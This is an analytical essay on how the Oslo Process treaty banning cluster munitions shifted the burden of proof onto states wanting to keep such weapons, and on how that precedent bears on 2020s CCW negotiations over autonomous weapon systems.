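# The Oslo Process ban on cluster munitions as a precedent for defining inhumane weapons

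## How the law judged cluster munitions before 2007

In Dublin on 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM), which bans bombs, shells and rockets that open and scatter smaller explosive charges over an area. The negotiations, known as the Oslo Process, are a standard case study of how states come to judge a weapon inhumane. People who want limits on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets from sensor data without further human intervention) study the case because supporters of the ban won it without first proving that every use of cluster munitions was illegal, and after talks in the usual UN forum had stalled.

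Much of the argument for treating the treaty as a precedent comes from Brian Rappert and Richard Moyes. In 2009 they argued that its main novelty was to shift the burden of proof onto governments that wanted to keep a type of cluster munition. Neither man was a neutral observer. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history by a UN researcher who attended the talks, describes Rappert as a US academic working in Britain on the ethics of weapon technologies who had followed the Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign's umbrella group, from its beginnings. Moyes had worked for a mine-clearance charity in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and elsewhere. In 2004 he joined Landmine Action, a British group that at first asked for a moratorium and later campaigned for the ban. Their thesis depends on the claim that the earlier law left the burden of proof with the critics.

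### How the weapon works

A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from a gun or launcher, that opens in the air and releases smaller charges called submunitions. The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a survey of government policy, puts the number of submunitions at from fewer than ten to many hundreds. One French artillery shell held 63 and spread them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, up to about two and a half football pitches. Many submunitions have both a copper cone that pierces armour and a casing that breaks into fragments and kills people nearby.

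Armed forces valued cluster munitions because they spread damage over a wide area. Riordan (2014), in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, gives the example of an airstrip, where a single large bomb leaves one crater that engineers can quickly fill, while a cluster attack may leave hundreds that take days to repair. Cluster munitions also suited attacks on the large formations of tanks and troops that planners expected to meet in the Cold War. Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, argues that they have become less useful as fighting has moved into towns. Docherty lobbied for the treaty, but the British government also expected precision weapons to overtake the existing types of cluster munitions.

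The same spread causes the first of the weapon's two harms. If civilians live in the area the submunitions cover, the attack hits them along with the target. The second harm comes from submunitions that fail to explode. They land on soft soil or catch in foliage, and may go off weeks or years later when a child picks one up or a plough strikes it. The failure rate was long disputed. *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention* (Hulme, 2009) gives a figure of up to 30 per cent, while manufacturers and user states commonly claimed 5 per cent or less.

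### The legal tests

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how states fight and which weapons they use. Before the Oslo Process, no treaty dealt specifically with cluster munitions, so critics had to rely on IHL's general rules, all of which start from a balance between military necessity and humanity.

The rule prohibiting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which chiefly protects soldiers, was of little use against cluster munitions. As Riordan points out, submunitions inflict much the same wounds as any other weapon that throws fragments.

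The rule against indiscriminate attacks seemed to give critics a stronger case. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Critics said that an area weapon with a high failure rate fits this description. Defenders answered that a force could fire it at an armoured column with no civilians nearby. Riordan accepts that such uses exist, but replies that civilians are almost always present in modern wars. Their presence makes lawful use difficult, but critics had to show that lawful use was impossible to condemn the weapon itself rather than particular attacks.

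The law judges a particular attack by proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a violation. They also have no common unit of measurement. *Out of Balance* (Rappert 2005), a study published by Landmine Action, quotes France telling other governments that international humanitarian law "supplies no guidance for gauging proportionality".

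Governments and lawyers disagreed about what counted as military advantage when weighing it against civilian harm. In 1999 a journalist suggested to a US general, Wald, that unexploded bomblets in Kosovo looked like attractive little packages. Wald answered that the earlier departure of Serbian forces would save more children than would die picking up "some small object accidentally". On that reading, military advantage is measured over the whole war. Under the much stricter British military manual, the advantage must be identifiable and quantifiable, and must flow directly from the attack.

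Views on civilian harm were similarly split. Christopher Greenwood, a British barrister, argued in 2002 that a commander should count the danger from duds in the hours after an attack but not in the following months, because the later danger depends on unknowns such as when civilians return and whether anyone clears the ground. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied that long experience had made the later deaths foreseeable. Rappert objects that Greenwood's unknowns are all things that might reduce a danger already known to exist, so Greenwood is treating doubt about the remedy as a reason to ignore the harm. This seems right about clearance, and nearly right about returning civilians, who tend to go home as soon as they can.

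A critic therefore had to pick a particular attack, establish what the commander could have expected, estimate the deaths, and persuade others that the later ones counted. She then had to show that the total was excessive compared with a military advantage that only the attacking state could describe. The state could answer that it had weighed the expected deaths against that advantage. Even if the critic succeeded, she had condemned only one attack, and the state could keep the weapon.

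### The British government's evidence

Rappert searched the British parliamentary record from 1990 to 2005 to learn what the government had actually weighed in assessing cluster munitions. He found more than 900 entries on cluster bombs, munitions and weapons, and compared what ministers claimed with what they admitted to knowing.

British ministers kept making much the same claim. On 7 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, said he was "confident that the right balance has been struck". Three months later an MP asked what reviews the ministry had made of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. The armed forces minister, Adam Ingram, replied that it had made none, although British forces had used cluster munitions extensively. The Royal Air Force had dropped 531 cluster bombs in the 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia,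 over half of all the munitions it used there, and British forces had dropped 70 more on Iraq and fired some 2,000 cluster shells. Ministers mostly relied on other people's casualty counts, which conflicted. One answer cited NATO's figure of 22 civilians killed in Kosovo, and another cited a UN figure of 54 people.

The government did have its own figures for failure rates. Ministers said for years that about 5 per cent of the submunitions in the BL755 bomb and its successor failed, and in 1999 the then defence secretary suggested that the rate in Kosovo might be as low as 1 per cent. Yet in May 2000 a minister told Parliament that British forces had dropped 106 or 107 of these bombs in the 1982 Falklands war, and that 1,492 unexploded submunitions had later turned up. Each bomb holds 147 submunitions, so 107 bombs would have released 15,729, of which 1,492 is 9.5 per cent. That is a minimum,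 because some duds may not have been found. A parliamentary committee put the Kosovo rate at possibly 8 to 12 per cent. For the roughly 78,000 submunitions dropped on Yugoslavia, a 5 per cent failure rate would mean about 3,900 duds, and a 12 per cent rate about 9,400. In early 2005 the government told other states that the failure rate of its air-dropped bombs was "unacceptably high". It did not explain what had changed, and it kept the bombs in service.

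Claims of military value were no better supported. In 1999 the foreign secretary called the bombs anti-tank weapons, but the defence ministry's own later analysis found them effective only against soft-skinned vehicles. Ingram made the ministers' one substantial argument in 2004, when he said that without cluster munitions British forces would need many more ordinary bombs or shells to cover the same area, and some of those would go astray. This could well be true of some targets, but the argument depends on which weapons would do more harm, and the government offered no comparison. Rappert cites data from Laos and elsewhere suggesting that people have fewer accidents with large unexploded bombs than with small ones.

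Critics faced a quite different standard of proof. In mid-2003 ministers said they had received "no proven reports" of civilian casualties from cluster munitions in Iraq. At the time, the monitoring group Iraq Body Count estimated that American and British cluster munitions had killed at least 200 civilians. The reasoning was also circular, because the proportionality test counts only foreseeable harm, and a government that collects no data on harm can more easily claim it was unforeseeable.

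Parliamentary answers show only what ministers were willing to say in public, and a confidential legal review could have contained more. Britain told other governments in 2005 that a board including lawyers examined its targets. But the board could only consider the information it had, and Ingram had already said that the ministry carried out no casualty reviews. In many attacks, air crews also chose the weapon themselves. Rappert's study covers a single country, chosen because it was comparatively open.

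*The Independent* gave the findings its front page. At the talks in Geneva, Borrie reports, the British delegation avoided discussing them.

### The consensus forum

Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty under which states negotiate protocols on particular weapons. A protocol on cluster munitions was the obvious way to avoid arguing about each attack separately. Docherty (2007), in *A Historical Argument for a Cluster Munitions Convention*, argued that a specific treaty would strengthen and clarify IHL and so make it easier to follow and enforce. Seven states had already proposed a ban in 1974 and thirteen in 1976, but the main users and stockpilers had defeated it.

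Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single opposing state can stop a negotiation from starting. In 2003 they agreed on Protocol V, which deals with unexploded weapons of all kinds after a war, but it contains no specific rules on cluster munitions and does not address harm done during an attack. In 2005 China and Russia blocked a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines.

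States that used cluster munitions, including Britain, maintained that existing law was adequate if armed forces applied it properly. Sweden had questioned this in 2005, arguing that it was hard to call the law sufficient if it did not take the long-term effects of duds into account. One could add that user states should have been measuring those effects if the law did cover them.

### Lebanon and the November 2006 conference

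In July and August 2006 Israel fought a five-week war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. The UN estimated that Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon and that up to one million failed to explode. Most of the four million fell in the last 72 hours of the war, when a ceasefire was already in sight. Docherty notes that deminers later halved the estimate of unexploded submunitions, but even the lower figure would be one in eight of those fired. Hezbollah also used cluster munitions, on a smaller scale.

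Civilians began driving home within hours of the ceasefire on 14 August. Borrie reports that unexploded submunitions killed or injured 57 people in the first month. By the end of September 2008, submunitions accounted for 215 of the 261 civilian casualties from unexploded weapons in the area. The duds included many M85s, which had a self-destruct device and which several governments hoped to keep. Hulme puts the M85's failure rate in Lebanon at 5 to 10 per cent, whereas the British government had stated 2.3 per cent.

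All this bore on whether later harm was foreseeable and how often the weapons failed, the two points that user states had been able to leave open. Observers could see the pattern without settling whether any one strike was disproportionate. People involved in the Oslo Process disagree about how much Lebanon mattered as a cause, and some states had acted earlier. Belgium passed a national ban in February 2006, and Norway declared a moratorium that June.

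CCW members met in Geneva that November for a conference to set their work for the next five years. Six states proposed negotiating a binding agreement on the humanitarian problems of cluster munitions, and the number of supporters rose to 26. In a declaration, 25 states called for a partial ban, covering use among concentrations of civilians and types that were, for example, unreliable or inaccurate. The conference adopted a weaker text, which provided for further discussion of how existing law applied. Britain had put it forward after working it out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. On 17 November, the last day, Norway announced that it would start negotiations outside the CCW.

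### From Oslo to Dublin

Five main conferences followed in fifteen months. The attendance figures come from The Monitor.

| Conference | Dates | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 22–23 February 2007 | 49 | 46 states endorsed the Oslo Declaration, a commitment to ban by the end of 2008 cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" |
| Lima | 23–25 May 2007 | 67 | First discussion of a draft treaty |
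| Vienna | 5–7 December 2007 | 138 | Discussion of a revised draft |
| Wellington | 18–22 February 2008 | 106 | 82 states agreed to negotiate in Dublin from the existing draft |
| Dublin | 19–30 May 2008 | 107, plus 20 observers | Adoption of the CCM on 30 May |

Ninety-four states signed the convention in Oslo on 3 December 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

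## How the treaty's definition reversed the burden of proof

The 46 governments that endorsed the Oslo Declaration promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but they had not agreed which ones those were. The phrase could mean only the worst types, or it could describe all cluster munitions, as "cigarettes that cause cancer" describes all cigarettes. Norway's letter of invitation had suggested the narrower meaning by referring to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. Borrie reports that the omission of "those" from the draft declaration worried Britain and other European governments.

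Germany wanted the declaration to include a definition. The Norwegian organisers resisted because any definition at that stage could have driven away either the governments that hoped to keep some of their stocks or those that wanted a complete ban. Most West European governments expected to scrap old models and keep newer ones with self-destruct devices. Britain coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the types it was willing to give up.

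The campaigners also disagreed. At a planning meeting in January 2007, Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada wanted to call for a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" types, which they thought would persuade more governments. Moyes and Thomas Nash, the Cluster Munition Coalition's coordinator, replied that CCW negotiators had spent years sorting cluster munitions into categories and that doing so again would fail. The campaigners compromised on "unacceptable harm". Borrie's doctoral thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012), credits this wording and the later "define-and-ban" method with allowing governments to converge on a prohibition.

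### Two ways to write a ban

In April 2007 Germany circulated a draft CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions that were inaccurate or whose submunitions failed more than 1 per cent of the time. Armed forces could have used the others for ten more years. Germany planned to replace them with sensor-fuzed weapons, whose submunitions search for individual vehicles. Under a failure-rate test, a critic has to show that a particular type fails too often, and a government whose own trials give a figure below 1 per cent has little more to prove. Outsiders could not verify the percentage. The draft also called a weapon accurate if its effects stayed within a "pre-defined target area", but did not define one. Borrie thinks many campaigners would have welcomed the proposal two years earlier.

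The Oslo Process drafts instead began with a broad category. The text for the Lima conference in May 2007 defined cluster munitions so broadly that it excluded little besides certain sensor-fuzed weapons. But its first article still referred to unacceptable harm, so a group of about 15 governments known as the Like-minded, mostly US allies, could believe that the treaty would ban only some cluster munitions.

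Nash feared that the seven governments steering the process would give way to this group before the next conference, in Vienna. On 26 October he wrote to them that splitting the category would confirm the belief that there were good and bad cluster munitions. He argued that if they kept the broad definition, states seeking exceptions would have to "provide a higher level of evidence".

The Vienna text, which came out three weeks before the December meeting, removed the ambiguity. Article 1 no longer mentioned unacceptable harm and bound states "never under any circumstances" to use or possess cluster munitions. Article 2 defined these as munitions designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions. The definition was followed by the words "It does not mean the following" and three lettered lines containing only dots. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to persuade the others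 to fill in a line. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the discussions on definitions, also had a practical reason for this layout. He found it easier to organise a debate around "what's out and what's in".

France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain argued in Vienna that accuracy and reliability should decide which types of cluster munitions were acceptable. They cited the ICRC, which had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC's delegates answered that these words described what was wrong with the vast majority of existing cluster munitions, and that the ICRC had never meant them as a test for exempting some.

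### The M85 in Lebanon

The failure-rate method required a weapon that could pass. The leading candidate was the self-destructing Israeli M85, which Norway and Britain had treated as the best of its kind. Its defenders cited trials in which about 1 per cent of M85s failed.

Three people compared the M85's performance in trials with its performance in the 2006 war: Colin King, a former British army explosives expert; Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist; and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears unexploded weapons. The UN clearance office in southern Lebanon assigned the charity sites where it knew there were unexploded M85s with self-destruct devices. The three analysed the failures there alongside results from the Norwegian government's tests at Hjerkinn, and put the failure rate in combat at about 10 per cent. They concluded that self-destruct devices might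 reduce the number of duds but could not keep it to an acceptable level, and they rejected the claim that some kinds of dud were harmless.

The 10 per cent figure should be treated with caution. Choosing sites because they contain duds could make the rate too high, since strikes that left none would be excluded, although any duds that residents had already removed would lower it. Østern had also been considering a study to discredit reliability percentages since May 2006, before the war began, and Moyes was one of the report's editors. But trials are also biased. When someone asked Dullum at an ICRC meeting in April 2007 why Norway did not test under more realistic conditions, he answered that doing so regularly would give Norway an unexploded ordnance problem.

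Governments that owned the M85 could have answered with field data, but at that meeting they offered little beyond denial. When pressed on why Switzerland trusted its M85s, a Swiss official finally replied that the Swiss had assembled them. The dispute over the exact failure rate mattered less than it seemed, because even if all of the roughly four million submunitions fired into Lebanon had met the 1 per cent standard, they would have left about 40,000 duds.

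King, Dullum and Østern presented the study in Vienna, and Borrie judges that it "effectively won the burden of proof battle". His history received Norwegian funding, and Norway led the process, so his judgment may deserve slightly less weight. But the British defence secretary was still defending the M85 at a meeting with campaigners in January 2008, and four months later the states in Dublin adopted a definition that banned it.

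### What Dublin agreed

At the Wellington conference in February 2008, the Like-minded states proposed exclusions to fill the lines left empty in the draft definition. Campaigners replied that an exclusion should cover only weapons that do not have the effects of a cluster munition, and that sparing a weapon that does have them would be an exception. Britain wanted to keep the M73, a submunition carried by helicopter rockets. It proposed excluding "direct fire" weapons, arguing that the rocket flies flat rather than in an arc, but it was hard to see how the flight path made the submunitions safer for civilians.

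The organisers kept these proposals out of the draft and circulated them in a separate compendium. Under the rules for the Dublin conference, the draft was the basic proposal, and on one interpretation a government might need two-thirds of the votes to change it. Defenders of a weapon therefore had to overcome a procedural obstacle as well as provide evidence.

In Dublin, MacKay questioned the supporters of each proposed exclusion about its humanitarian effects, in open meetings attended by King, the ICRC and campaigners. Proposals that relied on self-destruct devices alone, or on direct fire, failed. The resulting Article 2(2) covers any conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes munitions designed to dispense flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff, those designed only for air defence, and those designed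 to produce electrical or electronic effects.

The most contested exclusion was Article 2(2)(c). It covers a munition that has all of five features, "in order to avoid" indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
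- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inert if it fails to explode.

Docherty explains that the conditions on number, weight and targeting limit the area a weapon affects, while the two electronic conditions deal with duds. A weapon that fails any one condition is still banned. Three weapons illustrate how strict this is: an artillery shell filled with M85s, the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, and the American CBU-105, a bomb from the Sensor Fuzed Weapon family.

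| Condition | M85 shell | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No, dozens | Yes, two | No, 40 |
| Each over 4 kg | No, well under 1 kg | Yes | No |
| Detects and engages a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | No, mechanical | Yes | Yes, on the maker's account |
| Electronic self-deactivation | No | Yes | Yes, on the maker's account |
| Result | Banned | Excluded from the ban | Banned |

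Besides the SMArt 155, Docherty counts only two existing weapons that meet the treaty's criteria for exclusion from the ban: the French-Swedish BONUS shell and the discontinued American SADARM. Each of the three carries two submunitions.

### Rappert and Moyes's argument

Rappert and Moyes based their 2009 thesis on this structure. They wrote that governments in the Oslo Process argued about which types of cluster munition to allow, whereas debates over a weapon usually concern which types to prohibit. Whoever wanted to keep a type had to make the case for it, they argued, while under international humanitarian law a cluster munition was lawful until a critic showed otherwise. Rappert and Moyes saw the change as a precedent for later arguments about weapon technologies and the regulation of war. Moyes had helped to apply this method as the coalition's lead advocate on definitions in Dublin.

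The thesis fits the M85 and the M73 well. Governments that wanted to keep them made a case, other delegates compared it with the evidence, and it failed. If the definition had been a simple bargain among the owners of cluster munitions, the M85 would probably have survived, since Britain and Switzerland both fought for it. Spain and Sweden also had to give up weapons with electronic fail-safe devices.

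The reversed burden of proof fits the successful exclusions less well. The 20-kilogram limit began with Dullum, who suggested a weight criterion to simplify the definition and close loopholes. When he mentioned it in Wellington, French military advisers realised that it could exempt the APACHE, their weapon for attacking runways, and France and Norway began private talks. MacKay left weight out of the text he produced in the first week in Dublin because he thought nobody had yet made the case conclusively. The French were alarmed, and Norway reintroduced the idea the following week with a paper explaining it. The air-defence exclusion was a late British demand that Borrie calls "baffling".

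The case for the SMArt 155 and the BONUS was stronger. Moyes argued that a cluster munition is defined by spreading explosive force across an area, which a submunition aimed at one vehicle does not do. The distinction is sensible, but it concerns how the weapons are supposed to work. Docherty notes that of the three weapons that passed, only SADARM had been used in combat, in Iraq in 2003. Governments therefore accepted the other two on their design, a few months after the M85 study had shown that a weapon could perform far worse in war than in trials.

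MacKay placed part of the burden on the states that opposed every exclusion, as well as on the weapons' owners. Before Dublin, he explained that he would ask those states, "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" They could not do so for a weapon with no combat record. The reversed burden of proof seems to have decided the fate of weapons with a known history, while design arguments and bargaining decided the rest. Rappert and Moyes themselves later accepted part of this, writing that the limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms were pragmatic choices that reflected the technology then available or expected soon, and were not scientifically derived.

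### The objection about advanced weapons

Those two limits also ban the CBU-105. Its manufacturer, Textron, argued that it should not count as a cluster munition, because it attacks individual targets and has several backup systems to make a failed submunition inert. If Textron is right, the treaty bans a weapon that may endanger civilians less than some lawful alternatives.

Rappert and Moyes explain why the treaty limits the number and weight of submunitions even when each one can find its own target. A single munition with enough of them can still saturate an area. The weight limit helps prevent this too, because a manufacturer could otherwise shrink the submunitions and pack in more.

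This justifies having some limit, but it is a much weaker justification for the particular numbers. Twenty SMArt 155 shells release as many submunitions as one CBU-105, and the treaty permits a battery to fire all twenty. The comparison also shows that it mattered who took part in the negotiations. Germany, France and Sweden were in Dublin to argue for their own sensor-fuzed weapons, with Norway's support, while the United States had stayed away.

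### The missing military case

It is also unclear how hard anyone tried to meet the new burden. Rappert and Moyes observed that user states had rarely offered sustained arguments for the military necessity of cluster munitions in the preceding decade, and that the Oslo Process paid the subject little attention. The reversed burden of proof may therefore look more powerful than it was, because user states hardly argued their case.

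Some governments had privately concluded that they could manage without most of their stocks. A French official told Borrie that an internal review, finished shortly before the Wellington conference, had found most of France's cluster munitions to be of limited use, and that the BONUS shell could fill part of the gap. On the day the Dublin conference opened, several retired British generals wrote to *The Times* urging the government to give up its remaining cluster munitions. Landmine Action proposed the letter, but the generals' willingness to sign suggests that the army no longer valued the weapon much. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, all major possessors, stayed out of the process along with the United States.

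One can also read the silence as a success for the method. User states had never needed to document the weapon's military value under the older legal test, and in the Oslo Process the lack of evidence counted against them. But we can't tell from this case what would have happened if a government had brought good data to Dublin on the military value of a weapon it was determined to keep. The closest example is the sensor-fuzed shells, which many armed forces wanted and their owners kept.

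### Precaution

In a later article, Rappert and Moyes compared the Oslo Process with the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under the version adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Rappert and Moyes acknowledged that the Oslo negotiators had not explicitly invoked the principle, and they did not think it could settle by itself what to ban. They used it to ask who should have to produce evidence and what should happen in the meantime.

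Rappert and Moyes's main proposal is to treat the five conditions in Article 2(2)(c) as necessary but not always sufficient for exempting a weapon. The treaty does not define "indiscriminate area effects" or "single target object", and a future weapon might have all five features and still leave many duds. Under their proposal, governments would not permit a borderline weapon until someone produced reasonable evidence in its favour, and would formally review it after any use in combat. The SMArt 155 would then face the kind of scrutiny the M85 received. Its owners could reply that the text exempts any munition with the five features and that the words about avoiding harm merely explain why, and the drafting allows that reading too.

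They also wanted to extend the approach to explosive weapons in general, including ordinary shells and bombs. They argued that states do not normally use these weapons among their own citizens, and so should not use them among foreign civilians without evidence that this will not cause unacceptable harm. This proposal is far more ambitious than the treaty and has difficulties that they discussed themselves. Proving that an activity causes no harm may be impossible. Avoiding one risk can create another, as when a commander gives up one weapon and uses a worse one. Precautionary reasoning can even support the use of force. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government used similar reasoning to justify striking suspected threats early.

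Somebody has to decide which weapons should be presumed unacceptable until their defenders show otherwise. Campaigners against cluster munitions had to show extensive harm, repeated over decades, before they could shift the burden of proof to the other side, and no such record yet exists for a new weapon.

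## Applying the same method to autonomous weapons

In 2011 Moyes and Nash founded Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. It is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Each state conducts its own review and usually keeps the result private. In 2012 Rappert, Moyes, Nash and Anna Crowe argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that civil society groups should campaign on the reviews themselves. The British record on cluster bombs supports their argument, because ministers had vouched for a balance between military and humanitarian concerns without ever measuring it. Moyes returned to the subject at a 2016 meeting in Sanremo, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law published the proceedings as *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017).

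### From cluster munitions to human control

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that included Article 36, began in London in April 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. In a paper published that month, Article 36 asked what this meant in practice and proposed that the law require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Moyes and Heather Roff, an American researcher, later explained "meaningful" with the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer tells them to. That person is involved in the process but understands too little to control it.

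In a 2016 paper, Moyes listed what meaningful control would require. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the aim of the attack and the place where it will happen. Someone must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

Moyes's later work was about weapons that use sensors. Such a weapon reacts to a pattern of heat, shape or radar reflection that its designers chose to represent a tank, rather than recognising the tank as a soldier does. Moyes called this pattern a target profile. Anything that fits the profile can set the weapon off, including a tractor with a warm engine. On this view, a landmine, a missile-defence gun and a drone guided by AI belong to one broad category, because in each case a person activates the weapon and a sensor reading later determines where and when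 it strikes.

Article 36 proposed in 2020 that a treaty should cover a broad category of autonomous weapons. It would ban those that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people, and would impose duties on users of the rest. Moyes started from a broad category, as he had in the Oslo Process, where he opposed sorting cluster munitions into good and bad types before agreeing on a broad definition. Stop Killer Robots also urges governments to keep the definition wide and to write the prohibitions and duties within it.

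The second step differs from the Oslo Process, in which owners of cluster munitions had to argue for exclusions. Under Article 36's scheme, a weapon can fall within the category and remain legal, and campaigners have to make the case for each of the two bans. Moyes therefore kept the broad definition but only part of the reversed burden of proof.

### Three ways to draw the line

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016. In 2023 the group agreed that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law. It also agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation. The core of this formula is the old legal test, which a weapon's defender can meet by describing a single lawful use.

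Under the two-tier approach, a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. Its effect would depend largely on which weapons it prohibited. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed to outlaw systems operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few armed forces would want a weapon that their own commanders cannot direct, so they would give up little under this ban.

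The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is the fullest current version of the approach and a much stricter one. It supports the expert group's draft ban on using systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and proposes two additions. The first would ban developing or using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Most of the quoted phrase comes from the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so that treaty is a closer precedent on this point than the CCM.

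The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police and security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law permits them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

The ICRC's other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, and they can lose that status. The working paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers, a change that a bus-recognising sensor cannot detect.

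This version splits the burden of proof. Supporters of the ban on targeting people have to argue for it once, in general terms, and no owner could then seek an exemption for a particular model. The expert group's July draft would have required states to test the weapons that remain legal, including in realistic and varied conditions, and to ensure that they identify and select targets reliably enough. That is a sensible response to the M85, which performed differently in war than in trials. But the state that owns the weapon would presumably run the tests, and outsiders may never see the results.

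A definition modelled on Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) would ban the whole category of autonomous weapons and leave their owners to argue for exclusions.

The American Phalanx, a missile-defence gun carried on many navies' ships, uses radar to find incoming missiles and can fire without an order, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. It has lawful uses, so it passes the 2023 test. It also fits the ICRC's limits, since a missile is a military objective by nature. An Oslo-style definition would ban the gun at first, but its owners would have a strong case for excluding it. They could cite decades of service, a narrow class of targets and few civilians nearby, and the CCM itself excludes certain munitions designed only for air defence. They would also have to explain accidents such as one in 1996, when a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American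 aircraft towing a practice target. The aircraft's crew ejected and survived.

A loitering munition that recognises vehicles circles over an area until its sensors find a match, and then dives at it. Its maker can describe a lawful use, against an armoured column in open country, so the 2023 formula does not prohibit the weapon and critics must challenge particular attacks. Under the ICRC's proposal, the user could send it against tanks but not against lorries or buses. Under an Oslo-style definition, the owner would need to show how often the weapon mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, preferably with evidence from combat.

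Under the 2023 formula, a government could defend a drone that targets people by describing an attack on an isolated trench with no civilians for miles. A critic could answer that the soldiers in the trench might be wounded or trying to surrender, but would still have to show that no lawful use was possible. The ICRC would ban the drone outright. An Oslo-style definition would also ban it unless its owner could show that it reliably recognises surrender and injury.

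| | 2023 formula | ICRC's two-tier approach | Oslo-style definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun | Permitted | Permitted, with limits | Banned unless excluded; strong case for exclusion |
| Loitering munition that recognises vehicles | Permitted; some attacks unlawful | Permitted against military vehicles such as tanks | Banned unless excluded; depends on field evidence |
| Drone that targets people | Permitted if any lawful use exists | Banned | Banned unless excluded; weak case for exclusion |
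| Who must make the case | Critics | Critics for the bans, users for reliability and control | Owners |

The ICRC's approach and an Oslo-style definition differ mainly in how they treat a weapon when evidence about it is missing, and less in their likely results. Under the ICRC's rules, a new loitering munition with no combat record could legally be used against tanks once the government that owned it was satisfied with its own tests. An Oslo-style definition would make it illegal until other governments were satisfied too.

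### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) describes the set as an agreement among all 128 CCW members. The elements are not binding, and a conference that November failed to start treaty negotiations based on them.

Aurel Sari quotes the agreed definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". The Phalanx missile-defence gun may meet this definition, which depends on what a system is capable of, because it can also hit a crewed aircraft. A government that wanted to exempt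 its guns could argue that they fall outside the definition because shooting down a missile normally kills nobody.

Sari is more concerned about the word "combination". The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The chair said the new wording meant the same. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another component confirm it and a third fire, and these roles can change between attacks. Read literally, the new wording could make equipment that is not itself a weapon part of a weapon system because it might supply data to one, and the equipment might then need a legal review.

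The definition is broad enough for an Oslo-style ban, but the group used it only to set the scope of its rules, so a weapon that meets it is not automatically prohibited. Earlier drafts included a ban on targeting people and a limit to military objectives by nature, but the July draft omitted both. The ICRC asked for both to be restored in August, apparently without success. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, still called for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

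The March draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The July draft listed four measures for putting this into practice, and the ICRC urged governments to keep that detail. By 3 September, the day before adoption, the paragraphs on control were so contentious that the chair moved them to an informal evening meeting, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had also removed a paragraph because some delegations objected that the word "shall" sounded like treaty language. Switzerland said it would judge the text partly by whether it kept the two-tier logic, and thought on a first reading that it did.

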